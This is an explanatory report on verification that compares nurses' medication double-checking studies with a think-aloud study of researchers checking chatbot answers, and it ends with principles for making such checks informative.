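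For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. The results were:

| | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check, after adjusting for differences such as the nurse's experience. A ratio below 1 means an error was less likely with a double-check. Required double-checks had no detectable benefit, but nurses who chose to double-check made fewer errors.

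This comes closest to comparing routine checks with checks that people make because they see a reason to. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to choose a double-check, which suggests that some did so because they were unsure. Nearly all the optional double-checks were also primed, so if they worked better, independence was not the reason.

The difference between required and optional checks could easily have arisen by chance, though, since the intervals for the two odds ratios overlap a good deal. The required checks also covered riskier medicines, which often involve harder calculations. And nurses who choose to do an optional check may be taking more care over the dose in other ways.

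The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether such checks work. Westbrook and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), in which 82 nurses prepared simulated doses, some with deliberate errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs who checked independently found 77.7 per cent. If each nurse in a pair had found errors as often as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found about 89 per cent.

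Experienced nurses found 63.2 per cent of the errors alone and 82.5 per cent with independent double-checking, close to the 86.5 per cent this calculation predicts. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent with double-checking, so double-checking showed no sign of helping them. They did much better alone than as the first checker in a pair, which the researchers take as evidence of social loafing. They may have relied on the other nurse to catch what they missed.

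Independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly thought them impractical on a busy ward. Westbrook would therefore let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. That depends on nurses recognising risky doses, but they may miss them when an error looks normal.

### How researchers check chatbot answers

Like the primed nurse, a chatbot user who reads an answer and then looks for a source already knows what they are supposed to find. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers do this. The participants used chatbots of their choice for work they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one, and said what they were thinking while they worked. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

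Like CNTI's interviewees, participants tended to check answers that conflicted with what they knew or that mattered to their work. They also checked when an answer made a bold claim without a reference, or used language that didn't sound like the paper it was summarising. One checked a list because the chatbot had merged two of its items. But they considered how much work a check would take. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. In one case, the chatbot had named a slightly different AI model, and the participant thought this made no difference to the task.

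Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust chatbots, so many of their checks were made with distrust. But they could not tell which sentence was wrong just from distrusting chatbots in general. Several participants also put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and by then they might have forgotten what had seemed odd.

Their methods differed in what they could reveal:

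| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot for its sources | One participant asked three times and received invented references and the same two links |
| Looking up a reference elsewhere | This could show that a reference was invented, but a real paper may not support the claim |
| Searching the paper for the claim | One participant found "mind perception" but not the chatbot's "mind perception theory"; others found nothing because the chatbot had reworded the passage |
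| Asking another chatbot | One participant noted that two chatbots gave some of the same arguments |
| Recalculating an example | One participant tested a chatbot's figures in a programming tool |

When a participant looked up a reference that the chatbot had invented, the lookup worked as a check, because the participant learned that the reference was no good. Visani Scozzi and colleagues say that the lookup failed, and it did fail to produce a usable source.

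One participant, a researcher who had gotten inaccurate quotations from the chatbot before, looked up one of several quotations and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The researcher decided it was correct and did not check the quotation before it or the two after it. If a chatbot gets one quotation in five wrong, and the errors are independent, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of three unchecked quotations is wrong, even if a fourth was correct.

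Another participant used a version of ChatGPT connected to the research search engine Consensus, which correctly described a paper as a "study". The participant distrusted the chatbot and opened the paper's page on Consensus, where it was wrongly labelled a systematic review. They believed the label and, because they didn't want systematic reviews, discarded a paper that might have been useful.

Many answers also began by rephrasing the question, which made them seem relevant even when the papers they cited were irrelevant. A participant who only glanced at the opening and the titles would have found nothing wrong.

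The study can't give a success rate for any of these methods because it had only 16 participants, and because people thinking aloud tend not to mention the checks they skip without thinking. It does show how even a careful person's check can go wrong, and it may help explain why opening more web pages did not predict accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

### What makes a routine check informative

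A check is informative only if a wrong answer would probably fail it. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and a check never rejects a correct one. If the check catches four out of five errors, only about 1 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong. If it catches one out of five, about 4 per cent are wrong, which is hardly better than the original 5 per cent, though the user may now feel much surer.

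So the source must be able to contradict the chatbot. The codebook for *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) includes both solving the problem again by hand and asking the AI to recheck its own work. Solving it by hand is much more likely to expose a mistake, provided the student can do the problem. Even a web search may be less independent than it seems because, as Yazan and colleagues point out, the results may include an AI summary.

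The order of the steps matters too. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and only then look at the first nurse's check. Similarly, a chatbot user could work out a rough figure before reading the chatbot's, or search for the question rather than the chatbot's answer.

It also helps to test a specific claim, such as whether a long report gives a figure of 12 per cent for 2024, because the reader can then find that it doesn't. Someone who opens the report to see whether an answer is "about right" will nearly always find something that fits.

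People are also more likely to notice an error if they know what one would look like, and a general warning doesn't give them that information. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, as 70 per cent of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said it does so at least sometimes. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people verify its errors in three kinds of task.

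A user can check for a likely kind of error without expecting the answer to be wrong. An online seller who asks a chatbot whether a courier accepts her battery can be 98 per cent confident in its "yes". If she opens the courier's rules only to confirm that answer, she may stop at the first line that allows batteries. Knowing that chatbots often overlook exceptions would lead her to look for the size limit and compare it with the number printed on her battery.
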